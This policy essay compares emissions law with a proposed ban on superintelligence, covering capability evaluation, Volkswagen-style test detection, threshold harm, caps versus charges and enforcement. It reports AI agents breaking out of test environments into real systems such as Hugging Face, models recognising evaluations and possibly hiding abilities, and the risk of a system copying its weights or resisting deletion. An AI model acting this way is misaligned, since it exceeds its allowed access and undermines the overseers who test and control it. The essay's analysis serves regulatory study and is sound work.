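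So a poor result may show only that the testers failed to draw out an ability the model already had. OpenAI had made this complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it off. This is a developer's account of its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way.

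OpenAI had good reason to look for those settings, because a higher score was good publicity. Under a ban, a high score could get the project shut down. The people who know best how to get the most out of a model would have a reason to keep quiet, and the regulator's testers would have to find the right settings themselves.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Chance is another source of error. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

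If the true success rate is 30%, each attempt fails with a probability of 0.7. Three attempts all fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so a tester who stopped after three would have had about one chance in three of reporting that the model couldn't do it. Ten attempts all fail only 3% of the time. Lower success rates are much harder to detect:

| True success rate | Chance that 3 attempts all fail | Chance that 10 all fail | Chance that 100 all fail |
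|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Even if a model failed ten times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 1%, testers would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion.

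Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone who could make 500 attempts at no risk would have a 99% chance of at least one success. In a defended network, the early failures might alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

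More attempts reduce random error, but they don't correct a bad set-up. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a fault in the harness could make them all fail for the same reason. Repeated runs often give the same result. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Running the failed third again with the same set-up would probably produce more failures.

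AISI's results changed within weeks. The first version of Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model had got stuck in the office network before reaching the equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10.

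The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would have got six or more of them about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Either way, a certificate based on the April result would have been out of date by May.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

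Car testing is the part of emissions law most similar to AI evaluation, because regulators don't continuously monitor every car's exhaust. A manufacturer needs a certificate before it can sell a car model, and the emissions test for that certificate takes place in a laboratory. The car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays still.

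Volkswagen exploited this. Its diesel cars contained software that detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. EPA found that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. EPA oversaw the manufacturers' tests and also tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but only a non-standard test could reveal the software.

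The researchers found the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, knew that some European diesels polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible by pointing to the cleaner diesels sold in the United States, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The council asked for proposals in November 2012, and CAFEE won a contract worth about $69,000 (project slides, Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

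*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, through cities and up and down hills in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third met the standard except on the hilly route, where it exceeded it by a factor of about ten. The study didn't name the manufacturers, but West Virginia University's news service, WVU Today (2015), later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

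The same two cars were then tested on rollers at a California state laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.04. Cold engines couldn't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests had started with the engines already warm, which should have reduced emissions.

More than two years passed between the road tests and Volkswagen's admission. The team tested the cars between March and May 2013 and submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted the deception to California officials on 3 September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States since model year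 2009. EPA counts about 590,000 affected vehicles there, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports of 11 million worldwide. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*.

AI models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model tested scored 0.83 at telling tests from ordinary use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

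Good results can be harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, though this doesn't mean it is hiding an ability. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. By contrast, if a properly calibrated stack monitor shows less gas, the plant is emitting less.

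Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so the law could punish someone for it. An AI model might behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, and this would also be harder to expose. Researchers caught Volkswagen because they could measure the same pollutants on the road as in the laboratory. Watching an AI system in ordinary use shows only the abilities it uses, so the first sign of a dangerous ability outside the laboratory might be the event the ban was supposed to prevent.

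### What crude tests can catch

Measurement is improving, and the Volkswagen case is partly an example. Regulators kept exhaust limits afterwards, and EPA added screening for defeat devices and tested all the 2015 and 2016 diesel car models on sale in the United States. Within about six weeks, it also issued a second notice of violation, covering Volkswagen's larger engines.

AI testers are also responding to the weaknesses they find in their tests. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made its estimates for recent models noticeably more precise. AISI is building harder simulations with active defenders.

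A regulator may not need precise measurements to detect a large change. On the Standard harness, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and no plausible dispute about scoring would hide a jump of that size. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. METR lacked a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but could still judge from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research.

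This is a good argument for running the tests, but only while models still score below the maximum. A model far more capable than Astra would also score about 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of hacking tasks, partly because without the limit they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The regulator would need a harder test ready before each jump in capability, without knowing how large the jump would be.

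### A test with nothing to calibrate it on

Better tests would not solve a calibration problem that is specific to a ban. A technician calibrates a gas analyser with samples of known concentration, including some near the top of the scale. To calibrate a test for superintelligence in the same way, a regulator would need some systems known not to be superintelligent and some known to be, but if the ban works, nobody will have built a superintelligent one.

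Suppose the regulator sets the limit at a score of 80 and tests 50 existing models, none of which is a superintelligence. If all of them score below 80, the test's false alarm rate is unlikely to be above 6%. But these results provide no direct evidence about how often the test would miss a real superintelligence. They would look the same whether it missed one in a hundred or nine in ten.

People can serve as a reference up to the level of the best human performance, as they do for METR and ARC Prize, but a regulator enforcing a law against systems that exceed human performance also needs to measure what lies above that level. The regulator could also give its testers a weaker model in which someone has hidden an ability, and see whether they find it. This would be worth doing because it measures the testers' skill, but a team that finds what a person has hidden in a weak model might not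 find what a much stronger model hides by itself.

The regulator could also measure a series of weaker systems and extend the trend. Simulations of reactor accidents also extrapolate, but they rely on physical laws that engineers have tested on fuel, pumps and pipes. No comparable theory connects a score in puzzle games or hacking tasks to the ability to overthrow a government. AISI says that its own evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

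A drafter should therefore give high and low scores different legal effects. If a system gets a high score without cheating, it can do the tasks, and that may justify an order to stop training it. A low score could mean that the system is weak, that the testers used the wrong settings or too few attempts, or that the system recognised the test. The law should not treat a low score as proof of compliance, though it can treat a power station's reading of 0.9 pounds that way.

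## Setting a limit when the harm may arrive all at once

Even with a reliable test, a drafter would have to choose a limit. For air pollution, a modest error in the limit is rarely a disaster, because slightly more pollution does only slightly more harm. People who want to ban superintelligence fear that AI systems will do limited harm until one becomes capable enough to take control and does enormous damage. That pattern changes how a drafter should choose the limit and what counts as a small violation.

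### Deaths from fine particles

Sulphur dioxide helps form PM2.5, fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Epidemiologists have estimated the dose-response relation for these particles, which is how harm varies with exposure. According to EPA's *Environmental Benefits Mapping and Analysis Program User’s Manual* (2026), the most common form is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the death rate rises in a straight line with the concentration.

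Analysts use this relation to estimate how many deaths a change in pollution causes or prevents. Training slides hosted by the Pan American Health Organization, PAHO (2020), give the usual formula:

ΔY = Y₀ × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM)) × Pop

Y₀ is the baseline death rate, ΔPM is the change in concentration, Pop is the number of people exposed, and β measures how strongly the particles affect the death rate. A recent value for β comes from *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, a review for the World Health Organization. Orellano, Kasdagli and colleagues (2024) pooled 53 estimates and found that an extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre raises the risk of death by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4% to 12.7%. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.095 by 10 gives a β of about 0.0091 per microgram per cubic metre.

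Suppose a city of one million people has 10,000 deaths a year, and a fault at a power station raises the concentration by 0.5 micrograms for three days. The pooled estimate is for long-term exposure, so the table converts each excess into its effect on the annual average concentration.

| Excess (micrograms per cubic metre) | Duration | Rise in annual average | Attributable deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
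| 0.5 | 3 days | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 days | 0.008 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 0.5 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 year | 5 | 444 |

The three-day fault causes 0.4 deaths on average. This calculation leaves out the separate effects of short peaks, which researchers estimate from daily records. The harm is roughly proportional to the size and duration of the excess, so a fault that lasts twice as long kills about twice as many people.

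The true curve may not have exactly this shape. Orellano and colleagues describe six studies that found no evidence of a departure from a straight line. An American study found lower risks below about 10 micrograms, while large European and Canadian studies found a steeper slope at low concentrations and no level below which the particles had no effect. So a regulator can't choose a perfectly safe limit for fine particles, but none of these curves has a point at which a small increase kills most of the city.

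EPA based its sulphur dioxide limit of 1.0 pound per megawatt-hour on what scrubbers could achieve. The number didn't have to be exactly right, because damage rises roughly in proportion to emissions. If EPA had chosen 1.1 instead, a unit running right at its limit would do roughly 10% more damage.

### Harm above an unknown threshold

Threshold harm is absent or small below some level and very large above it. In the simplest version, an AI system causes no loss if its capability is below a level T, and a loss L if its capability reaches T. Nobody knows where T is. If the law sets a cap c and developers build right up to it, the expected loss is

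F(c) × L

where F(c) is the probability that T lies at or below c.

Suppose capability has a score from 0 to 100, and T is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 100. Then F(c) is (c − 60) / 40 for any cap c in that range.

| Cap | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0% |
| 65 | 12.5% |
| 70 | 25% |
| 72 | 30% |
| 80 | 50% |

A cap of 70 leaves a 25% risk, and lowering the cap to 65 halves that risk. A developer that exceeds a cap of 70 by 2 points adds 5 percentage points to the risk. A power station that exceeded its limit by the same proportion, about 3%, would commit a minor violation. If L is the death of all eight billion people alive, those 5 percentage points amount to 400 million expected deaths.

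Yet 95% of the time, the extra 2 points would not change the outcome. Either T would be above 72 and there would be no catastrophe, or T would be 70 or below and a system at the legal limit would already have caused one. A court that judged the violation by its visible results would usually treat it as a harmless technicality. To match the penalty to the danger, the law would have to punish the added risk, whether or not anything went wrong.

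### Why averaging fails

The coal rule averages emissions over 30 days, which makes sense when harm is roughly proportional to exposure. Breathing air with 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter for eleven months and 10 for one month should cause about as many deaths as breathing 5.4 all year.

Suppose a developer's most capable system scores 50 for eleven months and 100 in the twelfth. The average is about 54, which is under a limit of 70. But T is at most 100 in this example, so the system has certainly crossed T. The eleven lower scores don't compensate for the last one, because a system that has taken control does not give up control when the average falls.

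Averaging across systems fails for the same reason. A company with eleven weak models and one extremely capable one would have a low average score even though one of its models was dangerous. The limit therefore has to apply to the highest score of any single system at any time.

Emissions law uses shorter periods where peaks matter. The ozone measures in EPA's manual, for example, include the day's highest hourly value. But even with an hourly maximum, the operator can correct a high reading before the next hour. A cap on superintelligence has to work before any test shows a system above it, and capability tests have such large errors that a system with a legal score might already exceed the cap.

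### A probability with no failures to count

An engineer can find out how often a type of pump fails by counting failures. The equivalent data for F would be a list of AI systems that had crossed T, with the capability of each. No such list exists, and if the sponsors of the bans are right about L, nobody would be able to compile one once the first system had crossed T.

Systems that haven't crossed the threshold provide some information, because they show that T is higher than their own capability. They say very little about how much higher. Suppose the best system so far scores 55 and has caused no catastrophe, and three experts disagree about T:

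| Expert's view of T | Risk at a cap of 70 |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 60 to 260, on a scale extended past 100 | 5% |
| Anywhere from 60 to 100 | 25% |
| Anywhere from 55 to 75 | 75% |

All three experts expected a system at 55 to be safe, so the safe record doesn't support one expert's estimate over another's. They could review that record together for years and still disagree by a factor of 15.

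Raising the cap slowly and watching for trouble wouldn't solve this. On the second expert's view, once systems have safely reached 70, the next 2 points carry a risk of about 7%. At 90, the risk from the next 2 points is 20%, because T must lie in the remaining 10. Each safe step would improve the safety record even though the next step would be more dangerous. This assumes that T is no higher than 100. If T might be far higher, or might not exist, a long safe record would be more reassuring, but the regulator couldn't tell from the record which assumption is correct.

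*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. It recommends a low limit because setting it too high could do so much harm. That is a judgement about F and L together, and a drafter should present it as one, because a precise number in a statute can easily give the impression that somebody measured it.

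### A cap or a charge

A government can also control a harmful activity by charging for it. A pollution tax lets each firm decide how much to emit, while a cap fixes the amount. Performance standards are closer to caps, although a fine that a firm can afford works rather like a tax.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each is better. If the government knew all the costs and benefits, it could achieve the same result with either. In practice it is unsure how much it costs firms to comply. A charge then leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, and a cap leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman treated the regulated good as clean air and derived an approximate formula for the advantage of a charge over a cap:

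Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of clean air. C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit of clean air is worth less than the one before. A charge is better when Δ is positive and a cap when it is negative, so the cap wins if the benefits curve more sharply than the costs. Near a threshold, where a tiny change in quantity makes a huge difference to the harm, B″ is very large and negative, and the argument for a cap is overwhelming.

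Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. It is better for the government to order that number than to offer a price per flight and let airlines decide how many to supply. Offering a price would be efficient, but it could bring too few planes, which would mean disaster.

The same thing happens with the capability score if everyone knows that T is 75. A cap of 70 is safe, provided that developers obey it. A regulator might instead set a charge that it expects will make developers stop at 70. If developers value capability less than the regulator thought, they might stop at 60, and if they value it more, they might continue to 80. The average is still 70, but at 80 they have crossed the threshold.

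This argument is weaker when nobody knows where T is. If T could be anywhere from 60 to 100, the same charge leads to no risk half the time and a 50% risk the other half. The average risk is 25%, the same as for a cap of 70, and the charge also lets developers respond to their own costs. Each expert knows that the harm arrives all at once at T, but when they average over the possible values of T, the expected harm rises gradually.

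Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, found a similar effect in a model of the climate and the economy. When he made a catastrophic threshold uncertain by several degrees, the expected damage became a smooth curve. He therefore ran his main comparison with a known threshold, which should have strongly favoured a cap. Damage was negligible up to 3 degrees of warming, and anything above 4 degrees destroyed the economy. The best emissions cap outperformed the best carbon tax by more than $600 billion, but each produced gains of more than $34 trillion, so the choice between them changed the result by only a percent or two. With gradual damage, the tax produced $138 billion in net benefits and the cap only $20 billion.

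The cap had only a small advantage partly because it limited emissions, while the threshold was a temperature. In Pizer's model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could eventually warm the planet by between about 1.5 and 4.4 degrees. To be sure of staying below the threshold, a regulator had to set the cap low enough for the worst case, which was stricter than necessary in most others. A cap on training compute would have the same problem, because the link between compute and dangerous capability is also uncertain.

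Kaplow and Shavell raised a more general objection, pointing out that Weitzman assumes a fixed charge per unit when he argues for caps. They argue that if the government can make the charge rise in line with the harm, or adjust it as it learns more, a charge is better than a cap even when the harm is far from proportional.

In principle, a regulator could follow their advice by charging AI developers the expected loss, F(c) × L, but it would need to know F. If L were $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, each point above 60 would cost $2.5 trillion. No developer has that much money, so the charge would work as a ban. If L includes human extinction, there would also be nobody to compensate. Weitzman also noted that a charge is a poor choice when the regulator can cheaply run a pass-or-fail test but can't measure the output on a continuous scale.

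A drafter can therefore defend a firm cap, but the best reason depends on where the cap is set. Weitzman's formula supports a cap most strongly when it is set at the bottom of the range where T might lie. In the example, a cap of 60 carries no risk, while a charge that aims for 60 but might produce 50 or 70 carries an average risk of 12.5%. Higher up the range, the better reason for a cap is that the charge would have to be larger than anyone could pay.

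### Whether the danger would be abrupt

All of this assumes that harm appears suddenly at some level of AI capability, which many researchers dispute. That is a separate question from whether capability itself will suddenly speed up. Capability could rise smoothly and still cross a threshold for harm, just as water that warms steadily still boils at a particular temperature.

The usual argument for a sudden rise in capability starts with AI systems that do AI research. Better systems would speed up the research, which would produce still better systems. According to Scher and colleagues, this feedback could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years after AI automates the research. They cite independent experts whose median dates for that automation range from 2028 to 2033. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many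 years of progress happen within months.

Whether the feedback would do this depends on how hard each further improvement is. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of doublings fits within 24 months. A regulator who tested every three months would see one doubling between months 18 and 21, then growth without limit over the next three months. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy discoveries run out or experiments need more computing power, progress slows even though AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new economic model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

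Some evidence suggests that the feedback has started. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Casar has since said that a short bill against it should be a priority for the new Congress.

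If AI tools double the pace of research once, that is a large change, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. The runaway process in the first calculation requires each gain to produce another that is at least comparable. METR's estimate also concerns one company and tasks with clear goals, which are probably easier to automate than deciding what to research.

Outsiders can't rely entirely on the companies to tell them which process is under way. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed the use of its models, but METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also said the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research.

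The case for gradual change begins with the same trend lines. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, calculates that the length of task AI models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Going from 10-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks would take about a year at the faster rate and about two years at the older one. Either way, a regulator who trusted the trend would have months of warning before systems reached a cap. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, accounts for a sizeable share of computing costs. On that view, the acceleration comes from a temporary increase in spending on one method rather than from self-improvement.

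But trends across many models can hide large differences between one model and the next. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 shows how far a single release can move a score. In the example with T between 60 and 100, a jump from 65 to 90 between tests would raise the risk to 75% before the regulator knew that anyone had passed the cap of 70.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. An impressive new model likewise has little effect until companies build products with it and people learn to use them, and caution and regulation slow this further in dangerous settings. They also distinguish capability from power. A very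 capable system can lack the access or authority to do much damage, and people can decide how much of each to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they favour policies that make it more resilient over policies that try to stop the technology from spreading.

This is a good account of how AI changes an economy, but it is less convincing about an AI system inside the company that built it, where nobody has to wait for customers or approval. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation, not after years of commercial use. But although the attack was serious, it was nothing like a loss of human control, and people investigated and contained it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably see it as the kind of limited failure that institutions learn from.

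The evidence so far is stronger for faster progress than for a runaway process or a threshold in harm. If the damage from AI grows gradually as it becomes more capable, an emissions-style limit with averaging periods and fines could work reasonably well, but there is much less reason to prohibit superintelligence altogether. If the danger is abrupt, the case for a ban is stronger, but the assumptions behind an emissions limit no longer hold. Anyone drafting a ban has presumably accepted at least a substantial chance of abrupt danger, so the ban should be designed to handle it.

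### Ozone and climate tipping points

Environmental law has also dealt with harm that doesn't grow in proportion to pollution. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Early models predicted slow thinning over many decades. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. The models hadn't predicted this sudden loss because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar air.

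Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs, rather than calculating a safe level of ozone loss and allowing companies to approach it. Later agreements required developed countries to phase out these CFCs by 1996 and gave developing countries more time, with narrow exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Inspectors could count tonnes at factories and borders without having to trace ozone damage to its source. In the terms used for AI rules, this was an input-based rule that became a near-total ban.

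The climate may have several tipping points, such as the warming at which the Greenland ice sheet would eventually collapse or an important system of Atlantic currents would shut down. Scientists are unsure where these points are. The 2015 Paris Agreement sets a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, without naming any tipping point. Each country chooses its own emissions target and pursues it with ordinary caps, taxes and performance standards. Scientists usually judge the temperature goal by an average over about 20 years, so one hot year doesn't count as a breach. That is sensible for measuring a trend, but an ice sheet responds to the actual temperature and could pass its tipping point while the average still met the goal.

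The ozone treaty is the better model for a superintelligence ban, but it had two advantages that a ban might lack. First, governments tightened it after the Antarctic hole had appeared, while the ozone layer could still recover. Second, a tonne of a given CFC can destroy as much ozone today as it could in 1987, whereas Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly increase the capability of models trained with the same amount of computing power. A limit on inputs such as computing power would therefore have to keep falling just to keep the risk constant.

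## Correcting a violation after it has happened

Emissions law corrects most violations after the fact. The operator pays a penalty, makes up for the extra gas and keeps operating. The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, does this in an unusually simple way, but each step relies on something that a ban on superintelligence might lack.

The programme limits total tons of sulphur dioxide rather than pounds per megawatt-hour. EPA issues a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton, and owners may sell spare allowances or save them for later years. Each owner still decides how to cut emissions.

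### A thousand tons too many

Suppose a power station emits 21,000 tons in 2026 but holds only 20,000 allowances. The total comes from the station's own monitors, so it is hard to dispute. The owner has until 1 March 2027 to buy the missing allowances. EPA then deducts one allowance for each ton emitted. If the owner has bought none, the station has 1,000 excess tons.

Congress set the penalty at $2,000 per excess ton in 1990 and linked it to inflation. An EPA notice in the Federal Register (2025) puts it at $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The owner therefore owes

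1,000 tons × $5,200 = $5.2 million

and must pay "without demand", so EPA doesn't have to win a lawsuit first.

The owner also has to offset the excess, so EPA deducts another 1,000 allowances, normally from the following year's supply. If the station emits 20,000 tons in 2027, it will need 21,000 allowances, and the two years together will stay within the national total. The federal rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *part 77 excess emissions*, also allow EPA to seek further fines for the same violation.

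Buying the missing 1,000 allowances on time would have cost $200,000 at $200 each, a common price in the early 2000s. That is about 4% of the penalty. Allowances now cost much less because other rules have pushed emissions well below the programme's cap.

Owners have almost always held enough allowances. The power stations in the programme emitted 15.7 million tons in 1990, 5.1 million in 2010 and less than 1 million in 2020. Cheap low-sulphur coal, cheap natural gas and later regulations also reduced emissions. Still, Chestnut and Mills (2005), in *A fresh look at the benefits and costs of the US acid rain program*, estimated that by 2010 the programme would produce benefits worth $122 billion a year, mostly from better health, at a cost of about $3 billion.

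The offset restores the total, but it doesn't undo any deaths the extra gas caused. EPA has estimated the health damage from a ton of power-station sulphur dioxide at tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 a ton, the 1,000 excess tons did $50 million of harm, almost ten times the penalty. The country can tolerate this gap between harm and penalty because violations are rare and each one does limited harm.

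### Four things the procedure needs

| Need | How the Acid Rain Program meets it |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the violation | Monitors record emissions whenever the station burns fuel, and EPA compares the total with the allowances |
| Someone can stop the source | The operator can shut down the boiler |
| The damage is bounded | Harm is roughly proportional to the excess tons and stops growing soon after the release stops |
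| The violator and the regulator both survive to settle it | The company still has money, EPA still has staff and the courts are open |

Someone drafting a superintelligence ban has to think about all four needs, because a completed system might prevent any of them from being met. The drafters of the Acid Rain Program did not have to think hard about the last need, or even the second.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

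A slow correction procedure can work well for emissions. If a power station emits an excess ton in January 2026, the account may not be settled until March 2027. This delay does little harm because the emitted gas can't take further actions, whereas an AI system can keep acting for as long as nobody notices it.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI determined on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The sponsors of the American bill put the delay at "nearly two weeks" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which is longer than these dates support.

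For several days, then, the victim knew about the attack but not who had carried it out, and the developer was running the attackers without knowing what they had done. The owner of a power station is rarely this unaware of its own violation, because the instruments that detect it are on its own chimney.

Another incident involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show how much of the delay was in discovering the problem and how much was in reporting it, but a regulator who can act only after a report loses the same 84 days either way.

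MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's models also reached the internet from test environments run by other companies and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, but Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

Reporting deadlines would shorten only part of these delays. California's law on frontier AI, for example, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the 15 days begin when the developer discovers it. A developer that doesn't look hard for incidents could comply with the law and still report one months after it happened.

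These incidents were also relatively easy to notice, because a break-in has a victim who may complain. A finished superintelligence might sit on its developer's computers for weeks without harming anyone outside. The only evidence of a violation might then be the developer's own capability evaluation.

### Copies and supervised destruction

The American bill has a provision for a superintelligence that already exists. Sanders and Casar write in their one-page summary that the new federal agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", and the later press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, repeats the phrase. Neither document explains how the agency would do this.

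At a minimum, the developer would have to delete the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. But weights are stored in computer files, which are easy to copy. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about four and a half hours. In nine days, the time between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's attribution of it, the same connection could transfer 48 complete copies. This calculation illustrates how much could be copied during a delay of that length and isn't a claim about what happened in July.

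Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A stolen copy of a very large model is also useless without a lot of specialised computing hardware, and a government can find a data centre more easily than a file. A drafter therefore shouldn't assume that one escaped copy makes recovery impossible.

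It would be very hard to prove that every copy of a banned system was gone. If someone steals plutonium from a store, inspectors can discover that some is missing. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who watches the developer delete the system's weights learns nothing about copies elsewhere. The inspector would have to rely on records of every transfer, and a system that was good at hacking could have altered them.

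The agency would also have to decide what else counts as the system. Developers save many intermediate versions during training, and they often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. Even if every version were deleted, the code, the data and the engineers' knowledge would remain, and would probably make the system easier to build a second time. Regulators don't have this problem when a power station shuts down its boiler, because having emitted sulphur dioxide once doesn't make it easier to emit again.

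The bill, as Reason describes it, partly addresses this because it bans people from possessing systems with certain dangerous traits, as well as from developing, funding or deploying them. A ban on possession gives the authorities grounds to seize copies from anyone who holds them. It is much less useful against a copy that a system has made of itself on computers whose owners don't know it is there.

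Relying on destruction has a deeper problem. The second half of the bill's definition covers systems that could overthrow the federal government, and the agency that would supervise their destruction is part of that government. If such a system resisted, the agency could succeed only if the system were less capable than the definition requires, or if its developer had denied it the means to use its abilities.

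A system that could resist deletion might not do so, though. It might have no goal that deletion would frustrate, or the agency might find it during training, while it was still on isolated computers. Deletion could work in either case. The provision would also stop a company from keeping an illegal model on the grounds that it was too valuable to destroy. It is worth including in a ban, but it depends on finding the system while people still control it.

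### Damage that nobody can add up

In July, people did control the system. OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on its computers, and the harm was limited enough for investigators to describe. Even so, the first description was incomplete. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. An owner who discovers another 500 excess tons can multiply them by $5,200 again, but there is no similar rate for an intrusion whose extent is still unclear.

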